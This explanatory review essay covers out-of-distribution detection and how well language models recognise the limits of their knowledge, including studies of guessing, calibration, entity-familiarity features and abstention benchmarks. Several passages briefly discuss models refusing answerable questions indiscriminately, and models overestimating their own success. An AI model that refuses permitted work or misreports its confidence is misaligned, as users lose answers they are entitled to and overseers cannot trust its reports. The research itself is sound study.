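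| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Caught, per 10,000 inputs | False alarms, per 10,000 inputs | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

Every row describes the same detector with the same AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs, as Fang and colleagues note. The top row corresponds to a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, while a working scale is probably closer to the bottom row. When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%, with no loss of detections, for half the alarms to be correct.

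### Training for low confidence on noise

A ReLU classifier's confidence grows far from its training data, but Hein and colleagues found that training can counteract much of this. They mixed equal numbers of real images and noise images, and minimised

classification loss on real images + λ × average log of the top class probability on noise images

With ten classes, the second term is lowest when the network gives every class a probability of 10%. This method is called CEDA. A stronger version, ACET, first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on the altered image.

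The three networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and have error rates of 8.87%, 8.87% and 8.44%, so they are nearly matched in accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for using each network's confidence to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images outside that dataset.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
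| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

Both methods helped greatly with house numbers and not at all with CIFAR-100, the near set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ACET missed 12% of the house numbers and 71% of the CIFAR-100 images. An average over the two sets would have hidden this difference. A far test also needs more than one kind of input. In the last row, training with CEDA produced low confidence on plain noise but not on slightly altered noise.

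DAB had an AUROC of 0.922 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.852 for ACET. Part of the difference may come from better features, because DAB's network also classified more CIFAR-10 images correctly (95.9%, compared with 91.6% for the ACET network).

ACET reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks but doesn't remove it. In a test that scaled up noise inputs until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, the median scaling factor was 8 with ordinary training and 45 with ACET.

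### A "none of these" class with a guarantee

Adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs doesn't solve this problem by itself, because its score may grow more slowly than the others. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) make the extra score grow faster. If G is the vector of features that the network computes from an input, the scores are

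ordinary class: w · G + b

"none of these": v · G² + c

where G² squares each feature and every entry of v is positive. Suppose there is one feature g, an ordinary class scores 2g, and the extra class scores 0.1g² − 5. At g = 5 the ordinary class wins by 10 to −2.5. At g = 50 the extra class wins by 245 to 100.

Rashid and colleagues prove that with this score, no ordinary class can approach 100% confidence as an input moves ever further away. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest score in almost every direction, under the same mild condition as Hein and colleagues' theorem. Their network, PreLoad, has no codebook.

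The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. The far inputs are random noise multiplied by 10,000. The realistic figures are averages over six test sets.

| Method | Far inputs, CIFAR-10 network | Realistic, CIFAR-10 network | Realistic, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Even probabilities on extra images | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
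| Density model fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| "None" class without squares | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

PreLoad's guarantee probably contributes little to the realistic results. Real pixels can't grow by a factor of 10,000, and the squared term adds little for a glove whose features have an ordinary size. The plain "none" class, which has no guarantee, did about as well. Both methods trained on 300,000 random images as examples of "none", which probably account for most of the improvement. A discrete model compared with PreLoad should train on the same images.

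The six test sets also include two kinds of noise and only one near set for each network. If the CIFAR-10 version of PreLoad made all its mistakes on the near set, it would miss 36% of those images, but its average miss rate across the six sets would still be 6%.

The 20% figure for the plain "none" class is an average of five training runs, with an error bar of 20 points. One run that missed every far input and four that missed none would give the same result. A single run of either model in a matched test could therefore be badly misleading.

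### The variational information bottleneck

A continuous layer can also compress its input, and the amount of compression can serve as a warning. In the variational information bottleneck (VIB), as in DAB, the encoder produces a bell-shaped distribution and the classifier works from a vector drawn from it. The model also learns a summary distribution, which describes where the encodings of the training images usually lie. Training maximises

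log probability of the correct class − β × rate

The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the image's distribution to the summary. β sets how strongly the model must compress. Suppose the encoding is a single number and the summary has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An image whose encoding has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a rate of 0.44. If the mean were 4 and the standard deviation stayed the same, the rate would be 8.3.

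Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained a VIB on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The VIB's encoding had three numbers, and its summary combined 200 bell-shaped distributions. They compared the VIB with an ordinary network that was almost equally accurate (92.8% and 92.9%).

They used the rate as one score and the entropy of the class probabilities as another. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. For the "softened" column, they divided the ordinary network's class scores by 100 before computing the probabilities.

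| AUROC for detecting | Ordinary, entropy | Ordinary, softened | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Clothes upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| Clothes in mirror image | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| The model's own errors | 0.913 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.847 |

In the VIB, the rate was better at detecting unfamiliar images and the entropy was better at detecting errors. One handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, but the model classified it confidently and correctly. Other images had a low rate even though the model split its probability between two classes. Testing only on unfamiliar inputs would have made the rate look better and hidden its weakness at step 5.

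Softening the ordinary network had a similar effect without a bottleneck. It helped with all three kinds of unfamiliar picture and did better than the rate on upside-down clothes, but it made error detection much worse. This is a small study on one dataset, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. Alemi and colleagues also suspect that most of the VIB's most confident "errors" were pictures with wrong labels, so it is worth checking the labels before counting these as errors a score missed.

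CEDA, PreLoad and the VIB all use continuous representations, so a model doesn't need to be discrete to give a familiarity signal. The 200 parts of the VIB's summary resemble a codebook, but the model never has to select one. A discrete model could still give a better signal, but showing that would take a matched comparison with methods like these.

### When unfamiliar data look more probable

Density-based detectors flag an image as unfamiliar when a generative model trained on familiar images gives it a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that unfamiliar images often don't get a low likelihood. Models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than they gave CIFAR-10 images. The same happened with other pairs of datasets, such as Fashion-MNIST and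 handwritten digits.

The datasets were easy to tell apart. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes two of these pairs as trivially separable. A better generative model isn't necessarily a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment with a bell-shaped density model in which detection improved steadily as the model's fit to the familiar data got worse.

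The problem also affects models with discrete outputs. The models Nalisnick and colleagues tested included PixelCNN, which generates an image value by value and assigns a probability to each possible brightness level, much as a language model does with tokens.

This can happen even if the model's probabilities match its data exactly. Suppose an image consists of 256 codes, each independently "plain" with a probability of 90% or "detailed" with a probability of 10%. A typical image has about 26 detailed codes. A completely plain image is 9²⁶, or about 6 × 10²⁴, times as probable as any particular image with 26 detailed codes. Yet the model would generate a completely plain image only about twice in a trillion attempts, because there is only one completely plain image and an enormous number of typical ones.

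*Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis that splits the average likelihood into two parts:

average log-likelihood = −(divergence of the data from the model) − (entropy of the data)

In the example, typical images have a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 120 bits, so their average log-likelihood is −120 bits. A set of completely plain images has a divergence of 39 bits and an entropy of 0, so its average is −39 bits. The plain images are further from the model but have a higher likelihood because they don't vary.

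This explanation requires the unfamiliar images to be possible, if rare, under the true distribution of familiar ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), whose paper Fang and colleagues discuss, reject that as implausible for the datasets in question and argue that small errors in the learned model are enough. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes a possible error of this kind. If a model puts 0.1% of its probability into an interval 0.00001 wide and spreads the rest over an interval 1 wide, the density is about 100 times higher in the narrow interval, though only one sample in a thousand lands there. The paper proposes accepting an image only if it has a high likelihood and the model can also vary it in many independent directions. Sobieski and colleagues used the number of such directions to study malformed hands.

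Other explanations cover only some cases. The invertible design of certain models can't explain the problem in PixelCNN, which doesn't have that design. The simplicity of the unfamiliar images can't explain it when, as *Resultant* notes, both sets of images are equally complex. *Resultant* called the cause unresolved in 2024, and researchers were still working on the problem in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

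A common remedy is to divide an image's likelihood under the model by its likelihood under a second model that represents unfamiliar data. According to *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), the second model is hard to obtain and reflects someone's idea of what unfamiliar data look like. The division doesn't change the ranking if the second model gives every image the same probability. If it gives plain images higher probability, the division corrects the example above but may miss unfamiliar images that are full of detail.

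### Whether familiar examples are enough

These failures raise the question of whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector. The procedure must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

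Detection is not learnable if it must work for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources, because some sources overlap. Suppose shops start selling a new citrus fruit, and half of its photographs look exactly like photographs of lemons. A scale that identifies fruit from photographs should accept these as lemons if the new fruit is rare, but flag them if it is common. Photographs of familiar fruit contain no information about how common the new fruit will be, so no procedure that learns only from them can make the right choice in both cases.

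Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can't always be learned, even without overlap. Their proof applies if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way, and is generally finite for a network of fixed size. Without overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

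That last result does not favour discrete networks, because digital images already meet its condition. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, is one of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. That number is finite, so the condition holds for an ordinary continuous network too. It helps neither kind of network in practice. Fang and colleagues show that, with a single familiar class, the set of detectors must include practically every way of sorting the possible inputs, and specifying one of those detectors would take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ bits.

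A codebook of 1,000 codes would reduce this to 1,000 bits, but it can break the theorem's other condition for learning, that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never share a state. For example, the lookup gives (0.9, 0.2) and (100, 20) the same code, although the two inputs were easy to tell apart before the lookup.

### The 2025 reply

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results use too strict a standard. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, which means that a builder can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, whatever the sources are. Under non-uniform learnability, the procedure still finishes and reaches the required accuracy, but no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every case.

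| What the builder can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | Only with a known limit on how spread out the familiar data are |
| No overlap, and one source's density has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Yes | Only with the same kind of limit on spread |
| No overlap, and the familiar data fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
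| The same, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No |

If we assume only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, no procedure can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. When α is small, even the best possible guarantee is barely better than accepting every input. At α = 1%, the limit is 0.99%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error rate of 1%.

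If every unfamiliar input is further than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a rule that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input. At first the rule also rejects many familiar inputs, but these false alarms become rarer as more training examples fill in the familiar region.

This rule is a distance threshold like the one a builder can add to a codebook, with every training example serving as a code. It works equally well on continuous vectors. It may also need far too many examples, because a square divides into 100 cells a tenth as wide, but a 20-dimensional cube divides into 10²⁰.

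Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as gaps. This fits Hein and colleagues' results, in which training on noise helped with house numbers but not with CIFAR-100. If so, a good benchmark score may not carry over to a source closer to the familiar data.

The theorems concern what a model can learn about unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, so changing the architecture can't get around them. Whether a model uses codes or vectors, its designer has to assume something about the inputs it will meet, such as the size of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones. If the scale passes a test with gloves and grapefruit, that supports the assumption for those objects, but a pomelo might still be too close to a lemon for the scale to flag it.

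## What language models show about knowing one's limits

A supermarket scale can use appearance to tell most gloves from fruit, but true and false sentences don't reliably look different. "Lemons are a citrus fruit" and "Lemons are a stone fruit" differ by one word, and both consist of common words in a normal order.

Language models are therefore a counterexample to the claim that discreteness shows a model its limits. Everything a language model writes comes from a fixed vocabulary, so step 2 of the claim holds and no output can be off the list. But "stone" and "citrus" are both in the vocabulary, and the model can state the falsehood as fluently as the fact.

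A list of whole sentences wouldn't solve the problem either. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure that didn't appear in its training data. A system that accepted only sentences from that data would have rejected all of these, whether they were true or false.

### Why models learn to guess

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues published an influential explanation of why language models state falsehoods. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, summarise it as two arguments, one about training and one about grading.

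In their argument about training, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with sorting them into true and false ones. They prove that the share of false statements a model generates is at least roughly twice the share of candidate statements it would sort wrongly. A model that generated only true statements would also sort well, because the probabilities it gives to statements could be used to separate true ones from false ones. Birthdays are hard to sort because no pattern links a name to a date. If a model would missort 10% of candidate birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

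Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The table shows the average score for answering a question under this rule and two stricter ones. "I don't know" scores 0 under all three.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty for a wrong answer | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
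| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing always scores better than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 3 points, more than 75%. But Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, warn that rewarding refusal too strongly can make a model refuse indiscriminately.

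An internal codebook would change little in either argument. The result about training links two error rates of the same model and holds whatever the model computes internally. A codebook could lower both rates if it made true statements easier to tell from false ones, but rounding discards detail, which could include the difference between two birthdays. When grading rewards guessing, a model with a codebook gains as much from it as any other model.

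Designers can also add an explicit option for ignorance to a model's vocabulary. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that add a "rejection" token and train the model to give it more probability when the model is uncertain. This comes close to the "structural place for non-knowledge" that the essay *What Your Model Will Never Admit* calls for. The token lets the model express uncertainty, but the model still needs some other signal to determine when to use it.

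### Features for known and unknown names

Ordinary language models contain a signal of whether they know about something, at least for names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break each of a finished model's internal vectors into parts that people can interpret.

1. The autoencoder multiplies a vector x by a matrix, which gives a much longer list of numbers, one for each "feature".
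2. It sets every number below that feature's threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. It rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how strongly the autoencoder must limit itself to a few features. If a feature's threshold is 2, a value of 1.9 becomes 0, while 2.1 stays 2.1 and 5 stays 5. A feature is therefore either on or off, but its strength varies continuously when it is on. The language model itself doesn't change, because researchers use the autoencoder only to inspect or adjust its vectors.

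Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a language model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. From the vector at the last token of each name, they computed how much more often each feature was active for known entities than for unknown ones, or the reverse. To find features that worked for any kind of entity, they ranked each feature by its worst result across the four kinds.

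The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. One was active for Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown entities were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether these features affected the model's answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the model's vectors while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 refuse almost every question, and could also make it refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.

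The added vector was about twice as long as the model's own, and adding a vector that large might cause refusals even if the model normally made little use of the direction. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction. The model then refused far less often. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

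The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was made into a chatbot, but their features also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that learning to predict text produced the signal and that later training connected it to refusing. Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism, finding that the "unknown" feature weakens the attention heads that would normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

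This is good evidence that a continuous model can carry information about its own limits. But the signal responds to names, so it is closer to the familiarity boundary than to the competence boundary. A question about an obscure detail of Michael Jordan's life would probably activate the "known" feature whether or not the model had learned that detail. The hardest test would be the entities that Ferrando and colleagues discarded, about which the model knew some facts but not others.

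The signal also isn't discrete in the model itself. The autoencoder's threshold creates the sharp switch between on and off, and the model's vectors can vary continuously along the feature's direction.

### From unknown names to false answers

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, use sparse autoencoders to detect false answers in general. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on true and false answers, and turn its vectors at each layer into 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time.
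2. For each layer, measure the squared distance between an answer's features and the average features of true answers.
3. In the layers where false answers move away from true ones, find the 100 features that do most to favour the wrong token over the right one.
4. Train a simple classifier to recognise false answers from those 100 features.

In step 3, a feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by the difference between its effects on the two tokens' scores. If a feature has a strength of 2, and each unit of strength raises the wrong token's score by 0.5 and lowers the right token's by 0.3, its contribution is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6.

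True and false answers were about equally far from the average in the early layers. The difference in distance grew through the middle layers and widened sharply in the late ones. Chen and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The comparison seems too strong, because vectors in language models often grow longer from layer to layer, which could widen the difference without any abrupt change in what the vectors represent.

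They report that their detector beat existing ones on the benchmark they trained it on and on separate trivia questions. If so, a continuous model's features carry information about whether an answer is false, beyond whether the names are unfamiliar. But finding those features required examples of wrong answers paired with right ones, so someone has to build the detector.

### The gray zone at the edge of knowledge

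Known and unknown questions don't form two separate groups inside a model. An and colleagues asked language models trivia questions and sorted the questions by whether each model answered them correctly. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict this from the model's vector at the end of the question. The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of vectors, and the distance of a vector x from that boundary is

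|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where training sets w and b. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the vector (3, 4) is 4 from the boundary and (1, 0.6) is 0.08 from it, on the same side.

Known and unknown questions were cleanly separated far from the boundary but overlapped near it, in what An and colleagues call a gray zone. Some of the overlap comes from labeling errors, since a model can guess right by luck, or know the answer but give it in the wrong format.

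The paper's method, GeoDe, removes the gray zone from the training data by keeping only the 25% of questions furthest from the probe's boundary. It then trains the model to answer those on the known side and say "I don't know" to those on the other side. The table compares this with two methods that don't filter by distance. One sorts questions by whether the model answered correctly, and the other by which side of the boundary they fall on. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model both answers what it knows and declines what it doesn't.

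| Model and training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, sorted by correctness | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, sorted by the probe | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, furthest 25% | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, sorted by correctness | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, sorted by the probe | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
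| Qwen3 8B, furthest 25% | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe did best in every column, but its lead over the better of the other two methods ranged from 0.5 to 5.3 points. Cleaner training data helps somewhat, but users will still ask questions in the gray zone.

Suppose a model replaced every vector on one side of the boundary with a "known" code and every vector on the other side with an "unknown" code. The boundary would be perfectly sharp, but these hard codes would hide differences in accuracy among questions on the same side. For example, (3, 4) and (1, 0.6) would both get the "known" code, although the model might be right 95% of the time on questions like the first and 52% of the time on questions like the second.

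If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that can use the distance should answer the first question and decline the second, for an average total of 0.8. A model that receives only the code has to treat the two questions alike, so it averages −0.12 if it answers both and 0 if it declines both. With hard codes, the model therefore can't tell which questions fall in the gray zone. A larger codebook, with perhaps ten codes at different distances from the boundary, would let it tell, but only by approximating the continuous distance.

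Rounding also protects poorly against noise this close to an edge, where a small disturbance can switch the code from "known" to "unknown". It can't correct a label that was wrong because of a lucky guess, either.

### Choosing when to answer

A graded score can be turned into a rule with a guarantee, as Xu and colleagues show with a method called conformal abstention. The builder collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them, and gives each response an uncertainty score. One possible score is the perplexity of the model's own response. The builder then sets a threshold that a chosen share of the responses stay below, and the model declines to answer whenever a new response scores above it. The guarantee is

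chance that a given answer is correct ≥ (share of correct responses kept / share of all responses kept) × original accuracy

with a small adjustment for the number of questions. Suppose a model is right on 500 of 1,000 questions, and the threshold keeps 60% of all responses but 90% of the correct ones. The answers it gives will then be right at least 74.9% of the time, up from 50%. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the collected ones, so it offers no protection against unfamiliar questions.

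Xu and colleagues improve the uncertainty score by measuring how much the layers that store facts change the direction of the model's vectors. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers the model chose to give were right, the best result among the methods they compared. This is useful progress, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

The finite vocabulary makes one such score, the entropy of a language model's predictions, easy to compute, because the model gives every token a probability. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) used entropy to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Their method's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, was 67% to 70% on three question sets, compared with 62% to 63% for the best of seven other methods on each set.

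Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across answers, not whether the most likely answer is true. Asked to name a citrus fruit, a model might split its probability evenly among four correct answers, for an entropy of 2 bits. A model that has learned the wrong birth year for someone might give that year a probability of 95% and one other year 5%, for an entropy of only 0.29 bits. A rule that treats lower entropy as a sign of accuracy would therefore rate the wrong birth year as more reliable than the correct fruits.

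### How well current models judge their limits

Şenol and colleagues tested models on EHQ-3000, a set of 3,000 questions that they mostly shouldn't be able to answer. A quarter of the questions are about invented people, places and things. Another quarter are about events after the model's training, and another about real but very obscure facts. The rest come with a document in which the passage containing the answer is blacked out.

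The evaluation covered 14 models in August 2026, with search and reasoning switched off. The overall score combines how often a model declined or hedged (30%), how often it avoided stating a falsehood without qualification (45%), and how closely its stated confidence matched its accuracy on the questions it answered (25%). The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Declined or hedged | Avoided a flat falsehood | Confidence matched accuracy | Overall |
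|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

All of these models write tokens from a finite vocabulary, yet some made unqualified false statements more than four times as often as others, so discrete output doesn't determine how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge. Models that declined more often also weren't always better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini answered most of the questions it should have declined, but its stated confidence was a better guide to its accuracy than that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which declined far more often.

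The ranking is less certain than the decimal scores make it look. A program labelled the responses, and on a sample of 560 its four-way labels agreed only moderately with human ones (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The program also missed refusals and hedges more often in other models than in Claude models, so some of Claude's lead comes from the scoring. With human labels, the four Claude models in the test still took the top four places.

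Caution scores well on nearly all the questions, so the main score can't separate a model that recognises its limits from one that refuses too much. Şenol and colleagues tested for this only on the document questions, by restoring the missing passage in 259 of them. The models then answered 99.2% correctly, so their refusals depended on whether the answer was there. Testing the other three kinds of question in a similar way would require matching questions that the models can answer.

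Models also did best on the document questions, with an average overall score of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for obscure facts. A blacked-out passage is much like a missing entry in an exact store, because the model can compare the question with the text it was given. It has no such text to check for what it learned in training. Recognizing gaps in a document and recognizing gaps in learned knowledge may be partly separate abilities, since Nova Pro, an Amazon model, ranked first of 14 on the document questions but tenth on invented entities.

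*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier on 15 tasks. In one task, the models answered hard exam questions and then said whether they knew how to solve them. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. In a smaller comparison with 36 people, even the weakest group of people scored about 50% higher than the median model on self-awareness.

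That gap is weak evidence about the limits of knowledge. Of the four self-awareness tasks, Li and colleagues left out two that don't suit people and fixed the human score at 100% on a third, which asks whether participants can recognise their own writing. A model can also score well on the remaining task without any self-knowledge. The score counts the questions a model gets right and says it knows, plus those it gets wrong and says it doesn't know. A model that gets 10% of very hard questions right can therefore score 90% by always saying it doesn't know the answer.

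### Predicting success before starting

It matters whether an agent that acts on its own can tell in advance which tasks it will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older ones. Only Claude models showed a trend towards better predictions.

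In the second experiment, each model received nine task offers in a row and could decline any of them. An accepted task earned $1 if the model succeeded and cost $1 if it failed. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those tasks would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they gained experience, mainly because they accepted fewer offers. Their ability to tell tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't improved only slightly. Suppose a model at first accepts 95% of the tasks it can do and 90% of those it can't, which earns 2.5 cents per offer. If it later accepts 70% and 40%, it earns 15 cents per offer, even if its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had learned a better threshold for a signal they already had. GPT-4.1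 kept accepting nearly as many offers and earned about zero.

Barkan and colleagues report that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. This suggests that much of the problem is calibration. A codebook wouldn't obviously help, because someone has to set its thresholds too.

In their last experiment, they asked ten models for new estimates after every step of longer programming tasks. All stayed overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so later ones may do better, especially if the trend among Claude models on short tasks has continued.

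### Symbols that emerge in training

A defender of discreteness might reply that these models are less continuous than they look. Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that trained networks develop nearly discrete parts without anyone building them in.

Some functions inside a network make this possible. The sigmoid function, for example, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Near zero it responds smoothly, so inputs of −0.5 and 0.5 give 0.38 and 0.62. Far from zero it acts almost like a switch, so inputs of 6 and 7 both give more than 0.99. Training can use either range.

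Much of Boleda's evidence concerns grammar. In one older translation model, changing a single neuron switched the French verb from the past tense to the present. Researchers also traced how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop the model from copying that name, and a last group copies the remaining name, "Mary". The vectors are continuous, but the heads together carry out an algorithm that could be a short program.

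Griffiths and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the training data. Language and computer code follow symbolic rules, so a network that predicts them well has to approximate those rules, whatever it is made of. McCoy and colleagues found symbol-like structure inside networks, which fits this view.

The evidence for symbol-like structure in grammar is strong, but "near-discrete" may be the wrong name for some of that structure. Boleda counts a part of a network as near-discrete if it is small, affects the output, and handles a single piece of linguistic information in a way people can interpret. A part could meet these conditions and still vary smoothly. The feature for unknown names varies continuously in strength, yet it would come close to qualifying because it is a single direction with a clear effect on refusals.

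A circuit that copies the right name in a sentence about a drink would copy it just as well in a false sentence. If discreteness revealed ignorance, models should instead be best at noticing falsehoods where their processing is most discrete.

Facts about particular people and things are partly discrete. Boleda notes that at least two people are named Elizabeth Blackburn, a Nobel laureate and a judge in Florida, and a statement may be true of one and false of the other. A model with a separate code for each woman might be less likely to mix them up. But the model would still have to choose the right code from the context, and the code wouldn't show which facts it had learned about that woman.

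### Language models with codebooks inside

All these experiments on self-knowledge used models with continuous internal representations. Some language models have internal codebooks, including those in *Codebook Features* and ConceptLM, which predicts coded summaries of the next few tokens. The main results for these models concern how well they predict text and how easily people can inspect or steer them, so it remains an open question whether they would abstain at the right times.

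The matched test described earlier could answer this with a few changes. Two language models of equal accuracy will still know different facts, so the tester has to sort the questions for each model by whether it answers them correctly. Both models also need the same training to say "I don't know", because that training strongly affects refusals. The questions should include many that the models can answer, and the scoring should penalise both wrong answers and needless refusals.

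The tester could then train one probe on the discrete model's vectors before the lookup and another on its codes. If the first probe predicts errors better, the lookup has hidden part of the signal. If the two do equally well, the codes have preserved the signal, but the continuous model may carry it too. The tester would have evidence that discreteness helps only if the probe on the codes predicted errors better than a comparable probe on the continuous model, over several training runs.
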